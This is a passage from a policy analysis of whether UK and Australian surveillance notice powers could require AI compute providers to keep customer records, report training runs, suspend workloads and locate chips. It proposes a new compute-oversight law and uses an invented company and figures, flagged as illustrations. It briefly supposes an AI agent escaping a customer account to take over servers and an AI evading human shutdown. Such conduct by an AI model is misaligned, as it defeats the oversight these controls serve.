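| What the public can see | The law, but not normally who has a notice | The interception duty and police totals for notices, but not ASIO's use | The duty, technical standards and federal payments to carriers |
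| Enforcement | Injunction, then punishment for contempt | For notices, civil penalties or an injunction | Court order, with daily penalties |
| Main security concern | Little outside scrutiny of secret tools | Little outside scrutiny of tools built under notices | Every carrier holds a wiretap capability, with no CALEA duty to secure its whole network |

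## Whether existing notices could reach AI compute providers

Most companies that rent out computing power for AI could probably receive a notice under both Acts, but the notice could require little of what is needed to oversee AI. For example, a minister could require a provider to be able to hand over one customer's account details, but could not require it to report every large training run. The official texts discussed below mention cloud services and data storage but not AI computing, so what follows is analysis rather than settled law.

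### Four companies under the UK definition

Whether a notice could reach an AI compute provider depends on the phrase "facilitating the creation, management or storage of communications" in section 261 of the 2016 Act. A communication can be "data of any description" and can pass "between things", so no person has to send or read it.

A large general cloud company is very likely to be an operator, since the *Notices regime code of practice* names cloud-based services. But its chip rental business may have to meet the definition separately, even if its email business already does, just as an online marketplace is an operator only for its messaging function.

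Chip rental probably meets the definition, which covers a service that "includes" storage. Tarnbrook, an invented British company, rents 70,000 AI chips to 300 businesses, which upload their training data, keep it on Tarnbrook's disks and download the finished model. Tarnbrook's lawyers could argue that it sells computation and that storing data is incidental, but the definition doesn't require storage to be the main service.

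Tarnbrook's better defence is that it has only 300 customers. It therefore appears to fall within the 10,000-person exemption from the interception and equipment interference obligations, even though it has more chips than Heim and colleagues thought a frontier training run would need. A webmail company with 11,000 users and one rack of servers would not be exempt.

The exemption depends on how officials count business customers, which neither the code nor *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* explains. If each business counts as one person, Tarnbrook serves 300 people. If every employee with a login counts, and customers average 34 logins each, it serves 10,200. Counting businesses fits Tarnbrook's contracts, but counting employees fits the purpose of an interception duty, which is to reach the individuals who use a service. Either way, the minister could impose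 the communications data obligations.

An AI developer with its own data centre is probably a telecommunications operator for any chatbot it offers to people in the UK, because it manages and stores their messages. If it uses the data centre only for training and serves nobody outside the company, the minister would have to show that it "controls or provides a telecommunication system". The minister could argue that it does, because the network between the chips exists to carry data and section 261 recognises private systems. But that reading would make almost every office with a computer network a telecommunications operator, so it is doubtful.

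The data centre's location may determine whether it falls within the definition. A centre in Texas that American staff use only to train AI models has no link to the UK and falls outside. It would fall within the definition if engineers in London controlled it, or if another company used it to provide a telecommunications service to people in the UK. The 2024 Act added the second possibility, after techUK objected that the new definition would cover additional companies.

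A chipmaker that only sells chips is not an operator, because it provides no service and doesn't control the buyer's network. It might become one by running the server for automatic location checks, since that server would exchange signals with chips in the UK.

### The same companies in Australia

Australian law reaches these companies more easily. One category covers anyone who "provides an electronic service that has one or more end-users in Australia", and such services include those that let users access data over a telecommunications network. The government's *Explanatory Document* (2018), written for a draft of the Act, gives "cloud and web hosting" as examples. The general cloud company and Tarnbrook would each qualify if it had even one Australian user. Nottingham (2020), in *What limits legal access to cloud data in Australia?*, also treated cloud companies as covered, though he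 noted that he was not a lawyer.

A developer with a private data centre fits another category, which covers a corporation that "maintains" "data processing devices". The *Explanatory Document* applies this category to people who maintain data storage centres. The maintenance must take place in Australia, so the category would not cover the Texas centre either.

The same category covers corporations that manufacture data processing devices "for use, or likely to be used, in Australia". A chipmaker that sells worldwide probably qualifies, especially as a separate category covers the software it supplies to run its chips. The categories in the Act are wider than the summaries a chipmaker could cite to argue that it isn't covered. The Department of Home Affairs describes the framework as covering "communications services or products", and Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 49, 2018–19*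 refers to the "communications supply chain".

| Company | UK telecommunications operator? | Australian designated communications provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Large general cloud company | Likely: it stores and manages customers' data | Likely: it provides an electronic service |
| Specialist renting chips to 300 businesses | Likely, but probably exempt from interception and equipment interference obligations | Likely: one Australian end-user is enough |
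| AI developer using its own data centre only for training | Doubtful: its internal network may not count, and it needs a UK link | Likely if the centre is in Australia: it maintains data processing devices |
| Chipmaker that only sells chips | No: it provides no service and controls no system | Likely: it makes devices and software likely to be used in Australia |

### Customer identity records

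A notice must also have a permitted purpose, which in the UK means securing help with a relevant authorisation. One kind of authorisation covers communications data, which includes data about "an entity to which a telecommunications service is provided" if it relates to providing the service. Tarnbrook's record of who rents its chips fits that description. The minister could therefore probably require Tarnbrook to be able to produce a named customer's details "without undue delay" once officials had an authorisation.

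It is less certain whether a notice could cover information about the customer's owners. Since the 2024 Act, identifying details that a customer submits to open or keep an account can be communications data even if they are also the content of a message. The code's example is the name and address that a driver types into a car hire company's booking form. A customer's statement about its parent company on Tarnbrook's sign-up form would probably count. But the Regulations don't clearly allow a notice to make Tarnbrook ask about a parent company or check the answer, and checking is the main point of "know your customer" rules.

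An Australian notice could also require a provider to be ready to help with a warrant or authorisation, for example by supplying records in a particular format. The notice could not replace the warrant or authorisation. According to the *Explanatory Document*, the "technical information" that a notice can require does not include subscriber details. Nottingham found the wording on cloud customers' metadata perplexing, but thought a court was unlikely to let agencies obtain that metadata without a warrant.

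### Workload reporting

A UK notice could not require regular reports of every large training run merely to keep an AI regulator informed, because those reports would not help carry out any particular warrant or authorisation. The duty to tell the minister about new services and systems might require Tarnbrook to disclose that it was building another data centre, but not what its customers did there.

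It is harder to say whether one customer's records are communications data, which includes a record of "one or more entities engaging in a specific activity at a specific time" on a telecommunication system. A bill showing that a customer used 20,000 chips from March to May arguably qualifies, because the customer used the system throughout that period. Tarnbrook could reply that the bill measures computing, not communication.

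An Australian notice can require a company to report changes affecting its activities, but only if the changes are "relevant to the execution of a warrant or authorisation". The *Explanatory Document* limits this to warrants and authorisations already in force, and its example is a change to a service that a suspect is using. The company's help must also go to ASIO or an interception agency. An AI regulator is neither, so it could not use a notice to get reports for its own work.

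### Suspending a workload

A UK notice could not require a capability whose only purpose was to suspend workloads, because the authorisations it supports are for obtaining information. The government's overview of the notices regime, *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill*, describes these notices as making companies able "to respond to lawful requests for data". Even the equipment interference obligations, which concern hacking, are for obtaining communications or other information. Tarnbrook might have to pause a machine briefly so that investigators could copy its memory, but stopping a training run because it was dangerous would not obtain any information.

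Australia has a more promising provision, under which a notice can require a company to modify "any of the characteristics of a service". The *Explanatory Document* says this could include "blocking the delivery of a specific service to a target". If a customer were using Tarnbrook's chips to run an automated fraud, police could argue that cutting off the customer counts as helping to enforce the law on a serious offence.

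However, the same Australian Act expressly covers suspending telecommunications services, but under much tighter conditions. A senior police officer can ask a company to suspend a service to prevent death, serious injury or serious damage to property, but the company can refuse. The Home Affairs Minister can order a company to stop supplying a service that endangers security, but only after an adverse security assessment, and the order can't single out one customer. Given those conditions, a court might doubt that Parliament meant the list of technical help to create a freer power to suspend computing services. The purpose limit would also still apply, so police could not rely on criminal enforcement to stop a training run just because it was large, unless training a model without permission were a serious offence.

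### Confirming where chips are

In the UK, communications data can include information about "the architecture of a telecommunication system". Tarnbrook's record of which servers are in which building may count as communications data, so officials with an authorisation might be able to obtain it. Routine checks on every chip would have no such authorisation. The minister also could not serve a notice on a chipmaker that only sold the hardware.

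Australian agencies could serve a notice on a chipmaker. They can also use notices to help enforce foreign laws on serious offences, so an investigation into chips smuggled in breach of US export controls could qualify. A notice could require technical information, such as how to identify a particular chip from its replies to a server. Requiring a location check in every chip would be much harder to justify, because the Attorney-General must consider how intrusive the check would be for chip owners the agencies have no interest in.

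| Oversight feature | UK notice | Australian notice |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a named customer's identity records under an authorisation | Likely: these are communications data | Likely: this is help with an authorisation |
| Verifying who owns every large customer | Doubtful: the obligations don't clearly include questioning customers | Doubtful: no listed act clearly covers it |
| Supplying one customer's workload records under an authorisation | Doubtful: they may describe computing and not communicating | Doubtful: it depends on which warrant or authorisation covers them |
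| Reporting every large training run | No: it serves no relevant authorisation | No: reports must concern changes relevant to a warrant or authorisation |
| Suspending a workload on lawful order | No: it obtains no information | Doubtful: "modifying" a service may include blocking it |
| Locating particular chips in an investigation | Doubtful: existing records may be communications data | Likely: the chipmaker can have to supply technical information |
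| Routine location checks on all chips | No: they serve no relevant authorisation | Doubtful: they would need a link to serious crime or national security |

The UK's equipment interference obligations cover "any other information" that a warrant authorises investigators to obtain, which could include a trained AI model stored on a rented server. Perversely, these limits mean that a notice could require a large cloud company to be ready to copy an AI developer's valuable model, but not to routinely report how much computing power the developer had used. Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses might not protect the model because, as Nottingham points out, a cloud company that can already read its customers' data doesn't weaken any encryption by handing that data over.

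### The best argument for a wider reading

A government lawyer who wanted to use the UK Act for AI oversight could start with the code, which describes the definitions as "intentionally broad" so that they remain relevant to new technologies. The Regulations also exclude financial businesses, which would be unnecessary unless the definition of a telecommunications operator already covered companies that few people would call one.

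The lawyer would next turn to bulk acquisition warrants, which let the intelligence agencies obtain communications data about many people at once. If the agencies feared that a hostile state was renting chips through front companies to train a model for cyberattacks, they could argue that usage records from all large customers were communications data and that a bulk warrant could cover them in the interests of national security. They could also argue that a notice could require Tarnbrook to be able to supply the records daily. The result would resemble workload reporting, except that the reports would go to an intelligence agency.

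To stop a workload, the UK minister could instead try a national security notice, which does not have to support an authorisation but can be given only to operators in the UK. In Australia, the Home Affairs Minister could add "suspending a computing task" to the permitted kinds of help. This would make clear that the list covers suspension, but the notice would still need a permitted purpose.

This argument is reasonable when a hostile state poses a specific threat, but it is weak for general oversight of AI, where the authority wants to know about large training runs whether or not it suspects anyone.

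### Why stretching surveillance law would be fragile

British courts can quash a minister's decision to use a power for a purpose Parliament didn't intend. If government papers showed that officials wanted Tarnbrook's records in order to supervise AI development, a bulk warrant would look like a pretext. Citing national security would not be enough, because a Judicial Commissioner would also have to accept that the notice was necessary and proportionate. This would be hard to show for a company that had rarely or never received a warrant, since under the code, notices are expected to go to operators that need to act on warrants repeatedly.

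If the Tribunal agrees with Apple that ministers can't use notices to regulate the security it offers its customers, compute providers could cite the ruling to challenge any notice that used surveillance powers to regulate their services. A government that had based its AI oversight on the wider reading might then have to replace it quickly.

Secrecy would make such a failure more damaging. Suppose five compute providers received notices based on the same reading of the law, and four spent two years building the required systems while the fifth went to the Tribunal. Outside lawyers, unaware of the notices, could not have warned the companies that the reading was weak. If the fifth company won, the other four notices would be open to the same challenge, and the government could lose access to all five companies' reports.

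## What a notice power written for AI compute would contain

A legislature that wanted oversight features from compute providers would do better to pass a new law than to stretch the existing ones. It could borrow much from the British and Australian notices and something from CALEA, but it should not copy the notices' secrecy. It could also learn from non-surveillance laws that let ministers give orders to individual companies, sometimes in public.

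### Company orders outside surveillance

In October 2022 the UK government directed 35 telecoms operators to stop installing equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, in 5G networks immediately. They also had to remove it from the core of their networks by the end of 2023 and from 5G entirely by the end of 2027. The government used the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which lets a minister restrict a named supplier's equipment where this is necessary for national security and proportionate. It had consulted the operators and Huawei beforehand, and postponed two interim deadlines as a result.

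The government published the directions. Secrecy would have achieved little, since Huawei couldn't evade the order by learning about it, and publication let Parliament and investors follow the operators' progress. But the directions specified what companies had to remove, so they are a weaker precedent for ordering a company to build something.

Australia has a closer precedent in the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which gives operators in sectors such as energy, water and data storage general duties, including reporting cyber incidents. The Home Affairs Minister can also declare an especially important asset a "system of national significance". The head of the department can then give the asset's operator notices that impose up to four extra duties: to plan for cyber incidents, to hold exercises, to test for weaknesses, and to send technical information about the system to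 the Australian Signals Directorate. If the operator can't produce that information, the department head can issue a notice requiring the operator to install software that does.

The minister makes these declarations privately, because a public list of the country's most important systems would help an attacker choose targets. That is a fair reason to hide an obscure water-control system, but a much weaker one for the largest cloud companies, which any attacker could name.

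The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create a third kind of company order, and it covers data centres directly. The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and it was in the House of Lords in October 2026. NCC Group's *What the cyber security resilience bill means for organisations today* predicts that it will become law in early 2027. Data centres above a certain size would have standing duties to take security measures, report serious incidents and deal with a regulator, according to *Regulating data centres*, a briefing by the law firm Gowling WLG.

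The bill would also let a minister direct an individual regulated company to do something or to stop doing it. Under the government's policy paper *Power to direct regulated entities* (2026), the minister could do this only if a security or operational compromise of a relevant network or information system, or the threat of one, put national security at risk. The direction would also have to be necessary and proportionate. The paper's example is an order to search a network for a hostile state's hackers.

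This power would be useful in some AI emergencies. If an AI agent broke out of its customer's account and took over servers at Tarnbrook, the invented British chip-rental company, that would plainly be a compromise. But a paying customer who used Tarnbrook's chips to train a dangerous model would not obviously have compromised anything. The power is also meant for "imminent or live threats", so it would come too late for features that take a year to build. In the terms used for surveillance law, the bill would provide some authority to intervene but no capability.

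### Which providers to serve

A legislature could base notices on the size of the provider, the scale of a workload, or a risk that officials have identified.

Size is the easiest to check. According to techUK's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the government plans to apply the new security duties from 1 megawatt of capacity, or 10 megawatts for an "enterprise" data centre that a company runs for its own use. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt can run roughly 800 chips. The 60,000 chips that Heim and colleagues associated with a frontier training run would need about 75 megawatts. A 1-megawatt threshold suits a light duty such as keeping customer records, but is far too low for an expensive one.

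Electricity is also a poor long-term measure of computing power, because newer chips perform more operations per watt. A company could buy better chips every two years, multiply its computing power and stay under the same limit. The new US export rule avoids this by counting the chips' processing performance.

Critics of the British bill object that a small site can be very important. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, told MPs that capacity was a proxy for importance, and that smaller but critical data centres would be covered partly as suppliers to essential services (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026)). In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed letting the communications regulator, Ofcom, regulate a data centre of any size if an incident there would seriously affect the economy or daily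 life. Lord Ravensdale wanted regulators to consider how easily customers could replace a supplier before designating it critical. Both amendments are in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

Ravensdale's test works well for AI compute. A provider with 70,000 linked chips is hard to replace for a frontier training run, unlike one whose 70,000 chips are spread over 40 unconnected sites. The British exemption for small operators is based on the number of people who use the service, which works poorly for AI compute because it has little to do with computing power.

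The best trigger for a notice is probably a published threshold of computing capacity, below which no notice is possible, plus written reasons why the particular provider needs the feature. The scale of a workload can trigger a report under a standing rule, but it isn't a sensible trigger for a notice because a 90-day training run would end before officials finished consulting the provider. An identified risk has a similar problem if it means a live threat, as it does in the bill.

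### What a notice could demand

The British method of a closed list approved by Parliament suits AI compute well. The list might contain the four features that recur in proposals: verified customer records, workload reports, the ability to suspend a single workload, and evidence of where chips are.

A closed list of oversight features must not include a catch-all item. Kidron and two other peers have proposed "red lines" for AI products under the cyber bill. Six are fairly specific, such as evading human shutdown, but the seventh covers any other capability found to compromise the security of data or services. A similar item in the list of oversight features would let officials demand almost anything.

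The list should also be as precise as the British interception rules. A rule on suspending workloads, for example, might require the provider to save the progress of a named customer's task and halt it within an hour, without interrupting other customers' tasks. The provider should choose how to design this capability, as companies do under CALEA.

Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses is worth copying in purpose but not in wording, since "class of technology" would be no clearer for data centres than for messaging apps. A compute law could instead name the results it forbids. It could prohibit any feature that lets the provider or the government read a customer's code, data or model, and any single command that can halt every customer's work. It could also bar notices from making a provider withdraw confidential computing, which hides a customer's work from the provider.

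The drawback of these bans is that a provider unable to look inside a workload can't tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one of the same size. An authority would have to learn which it is from the developer.

### Who approves and who gets a hearing

Under the cyber bill, a minister could issue a direction without a judge's approval, and the company could seek judicial review afterwards. Acting without prior approval is defensible when hackers are already inside a network. An oversight feature takes months to build, so there is time for independent approval before a notice is issued.

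A compute law could combine Britain's requirement that a judge approve each notice with Australia's use of an expert report. An expert would report on every proposed notice, whether or not the provider asked, and a judge would read the report and hear from the provider before deciding whether to approve the notice. In 2020 the Australian monitor proposed something close to this, a tribunal with technical advice.

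Governments buy AI services, promote their own AI industries and want data centres built, which is a further reason for an outside decision. A minister might spare a company that had just promised a large investment, and a judge couldn't correct that, because judges review only the notices that ministers propose. Published criteria for choosing providers would at least let outsiders notice which companies had been left out.

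Both surveillance laws require consultation with too few parties. The cyber bill is better because the minister must normally consult "any other relevant parties" as well as the company. For compute, these parties should include the AI developers who rent the chips, and the chipmaker if the feature depends on the chipmaker's firmware. The Huawei directions show that a government can openly consult the affected companies and the supplier and still act.

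### Permission to use a feature

Like a surveillance notice, a compute notice should require a provider to build a capability but leave permission to use it to a separate authorisation. Existing warrants to obtain information can't authorise halting a training run, so the new law would have to create authorisations that cover the capabilities it requires.

| Feature | Suitable permission to use it |
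|---|---|
| Identity and ownership records | Written demand from the regulator, which the provider can contest |
| One customer's detailed usage records | Approval by a judge or tribunal |
| Suspending a workload | Court order, or in an emergency a minister's order that a judge reviews within 48 hours |
| Evidence of where chips are | Routine inspection, on terms set out in the Act |

A suspension power needs the most care. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers in the cyber bill to shut down data centres when national security is under threat (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). He called them a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway AI system.

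That amendment would let a minister order a workload stopped without ensuring that the provider could stop only that workload. If Tarnbrook could only switch off a whole building, an order aimed at one customer might stop work for dozens of others, perhaps including a hospital. A minister who knew this would hesitate, possibly for too long. Being able to stop a single workload makes a lawful order less harmful, so ministers could use it more readily. It also makes misuse easier, because a government could stop a company it disliked without causing a noticeable outage. The 48-hour review should therefore be compulsory, even if the customer doesn't ask for it.

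### Duration and cost

Britain's two-year limit fits AI compute reasonably well. Providers replace their chips and scheduling software often, so a requirement written for one generation of hardware may make little sense for the next. Australia's 12-month limit would be too short for a feature that takes most of a year to build. The two years could start when the feature is working, with an early review if the provider changes its hardware. The British rule that lets ministers extend a whole notice by adding one requirement should be left out, because it postpones the review of every other requirement.

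A compute law also shouldn't copy the British restriction on product changes during a review, which exists to stop a company from making messages unreadable before a decision. A compute provider can still cut off a customer whatever it changes, so the government would lose much less by waiting.

The cyber bill goes further on cost than CALEA, which leaves carriers to pay for most newer equipment. According to ADS Group's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, regulators will be able to recover the full cost of their own work under the regime and will have to show how they use the money.

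Companies should pay for identity and usage records, which they largely keep already for billing. It makes more sense for the government to pay for a feature, such as precise suspension, that serves only the state and that competitors don't have to build. But the largest compute providers are among the richest companies in the world, and taxpayers may resent paying them. A legislature could cap the contribution for very large companies and publish each payment, as CALEA requires.

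The penalty has to be large enough to deter a company from refusing a notice. Under the cyber bill, a company that disobeys a direction could be fined up to 10 per cent of turnover or £17 million, whichever is higher. This penalty is far better suited to a global cloud company than Australia's fixed maximum.

### Does the reason for secrecy hold?

Police hide capabilities because there are many suspects, officials don't know who most of them are, and each can change email provider in minutes. But the authority already knows who a frontier AI developer is, and the developer can't switch compute provider quickly, because moving a training run means negotiating a new contract and transferring enormous amounts of data. Its engineers would probably learn about a suspension feature anyway, since they would have to make their software save progress when a halt order arrived.

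Publication could also deter misreporting, which a secret feature can't do. A developer that knows every large provider keeps verified records has more reason to report its own training runs honestly. Nobody has tested how strong this effect would be for AI compute, and a developer determined to break the rules might ignore it.

Other governments are a second audience for a published notice. A state that worries about dangerous AI development in Britain will not be reassured by a capability it doesn't know about. If it learns of the capability through a leak, it may assume that Britain built it to spy on foreign companies' models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that managing AI risk may increasingly depend on independently verifying important claims about how companies develop and run their systems, and promised to explore how British hardware expertise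 could help. If states are to verify such claims, each must know what the other can measure. Publishing a notice would only be a start, because it would show that a provider has a duty without showing that it has complied.

Secrecy is easier to justify in three situations. First, a customer may be hiding its identity. A hostile state might rent chips through several front companies and adapt to the provider's checks, much as a criminal would. If it learned that Tarnbrook investigates any new customer that uses more than 5,000 chips, it could rent 4,900 through each front. Second, a public suspension order could ruin an investigation in progress. Third, an attacker could use the design of the suspension tool to find a way in.

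None of these requires the government to keep the notice itself secret. The money laundering rules that banks must follow are public, but banks don't disclose which patterns they treat as suspicious, and British law forbids them to warn a customer in ways that might damage an investigation. A compute law could similarly make notices public while keeping detection methods and investigations secret.

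| Information | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The law, the list of features and the capacity threshold | Public |
| The provider's name, the features required and the expiry date | Public when the notice is given |
| Number of times the authority used each feature | Public every year |
| A particular suspension or demand for records | Secret until publication would no longer harm an investigation |
| Warning signs of front companies, and the design of the tools | Secret, but open to vetted independent testers |

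Providers might object that customers would avoid a company with a published notice. This is a real concern if only one of several rivals has a notice, but less of one if all the largest providers receive similar notices on the same day, as the telecoms operators did in the Huawei case.

The cyber bill makes publication the default but leaves wide exceptions. The minister must lay a copy of each direction before Parliament, unless doing so would be contrary to national security or would unreasonably damage someone's commercial interests. The minister can also require the company not to disclose information, with fines of up to £10 million. In committee in February 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament would have some way to scrutinise directions that the government had redacted for national security. The minister replied "Yes", but two weeks later Spencer raised the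 matter again on a point of order (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026)).

A compute law should settle that question in its text. If the minister wants to withhold a notice, the judge who approves it could also decide whether the reasons justify withholding it and for how long, though commercial embarrassment shouldn't be enough.

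### What happens when workloads move

Notices cover only the companies that receive them, so their value depends on how concentrated the market is and how many customers leave the covered providers. The figures in the following example are invented, but they follow the pattern Heim and colleagues described, in which a few very large providers dominate.

Suppose a country has 15 compute providers, which together host 100 units of AI work large enough to concern its government. The four largest host 30, 22, 16 and 12 units, or 80 in total, and the other 11 share the remaining 20. The government can either give notices to the four largest or place a duty on all 15. Suppose 10 units then move from the four largest to smaller providers.

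| Approach | Units covered before the move | Units covered after it |
|---|---|---|
| Notices to the four largest | 80 | 70 |
| Notices to the four largest, then to two more | 80 | 88 |
| Duty on all 15 | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, the government responds by serving notices on the two smaller providers that gained most. They hosted 11 units at the start and received seven of the 10 that moved, so the new notices add 18 units to the 70, and coverage ends up higher than it began. But if consultation, approval and engineering take nine months, a developer could complete three 90-day training runs in that time.

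Moving to a smaller provider is also harder than this calculation implies. The 11 smaller providers would have to take on 50 per cent more work, and most couldn't host a frontier training run. These limits strengthen the case for notices in a concentrated market. If the four largest providers hosted only 60 units, notices would start at 60 per cent coverage and fall to 50, and the case for a duty on everyone would be much stronger.

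A worse problem, which the average can hide, is that the customers who move may be the ones the government most wants to watch. Suppose 12 of the 100 units belong to developers with a record of evading rules, and nine of those 12 are with the four largest providers. If eight of those nine are among the 10 units that move, total coverage is still 70 per cent, but coverage of those developers falls from nine units in 12 to one.

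Neither approach prevents work from going abroad. If the 10 units left the country, the duty on all providers would cover 90 of the original 100 units, and the notices would cover 70.

Cost, however, is a reason to exempt smaller providers from some requirements. If a precise suspension feature costs £10 million per provider, notices to four companies cost £40 million, or £500,000 for each unit covered. Extending the feature to the other 11 costs another £110 million for 20 more units, or £5.5 million each. If customer records cost £200,000 per provider, the same extension would cost £2.2 million, or £110,000 a unit. It makes sense to require the cheap feature everywhere and the expensive one only where it will cover a lot of work.

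### A light duty for all and notices for costly features

Those numbers support combining industry-wide duties with individual notices. Every provider above a low capacity threshold would verify the identity and ultimate owners of its large customers, keep usage records for a fixed period, and report when a customer's computing passed a published limit. These duties would also apply to AI developers that run their own data centres. With a judge's approval, a minister could also give a few providers notices requiring them to develop the capability for precise suspension and automatic chip-location checks. If a chip's signed reply to a location check depends on the chipmaker's firmware, the chipmaker would receive a location notice too.

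The two parts support each other. With notices alone, officials would have to guess which company matters. Reports under the general duty would show them that two smaller providers had suddenly gained seven units of work, and they could begin talks with those providers before the next large training run.

Singapore has recently adopted something like the general part for security, though not for AI oversight. Its Digital Infrastructure Bill, passed in October 2026, requires licences for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres, with fines of up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of a firm's turnover in Singapore (Lee 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). Besides allowing directions to individual companies, the UK's cyber bill would let ministers direct regulators to change the guidance they give a whole sector, according to the government's *Power to direct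 regulators*. Canada's bill also combines general duties with individual orders, but it lets an order override the published rules. In a compute law, the published rules should prevail over notices, which should be able to add only listed features.

One objection is that a light duty won't stay light, and the cyber bill is an example. In August 2026 the government proposed adding powers to it, including a possible ban on essential services buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). On 19 October it tabled an amendment on AI, leaving the details to secondary legislation after consultation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

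Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, complains that this amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, and that Parliament would have hardly any time to examine it. The complaint about timing is sound even if one wants the powers, because the bill started with network security and acquired rules for AI developers at almost the last stage. Closed lists and votes in Parliament slow this kind of expansion but can't prevent it, since a later Parliament can amend any list.

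Smith also fears that regulation will reduce Britain's access to the best models, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. These figures are weak evidence against a compute duty, because they concern where companies release finished models, not where they rent chips, and the British delays happened before the new clause existed. It is still reasonable to worry about location. A developer can train a model in another country and sell it in Britain, so a demanding British duty might move data centres without improving oversight. This is a good reason for the general duty to require little beyond the records that providers already hold.

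A third objection is that a foreign intelligence service could steal the usage reports from every provider and learn who was training what, and when. Salt Typhoon's hackers stole information about court-ordered surveillance from poorly protected American networks, and a government database of AI training runs would be at least as attractive a target. The law can reduce this danger by having providers keep the detailed records and send the government only a customer's name, a date and an approximate amount of computing. It should also require providers to secure their whole networks, which CALEA, as currently interpreted, does not.

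The hardest problem for the hybrid is a company that is both the compute provider and the AI developer. It would verify its own identity, report its own training runs and, under a notice, build the switch for stopping its own workloads. An order to suspend a workload would go to the people with the strongest reason to delay. Notices to these companies would need something the surveillance laws never had to include, such as inspectors with a right to test the switch without warning, or an independent operator who controls it. Either would be expensive and intrusive, and would matter most at the few companies that train the most powerful models.
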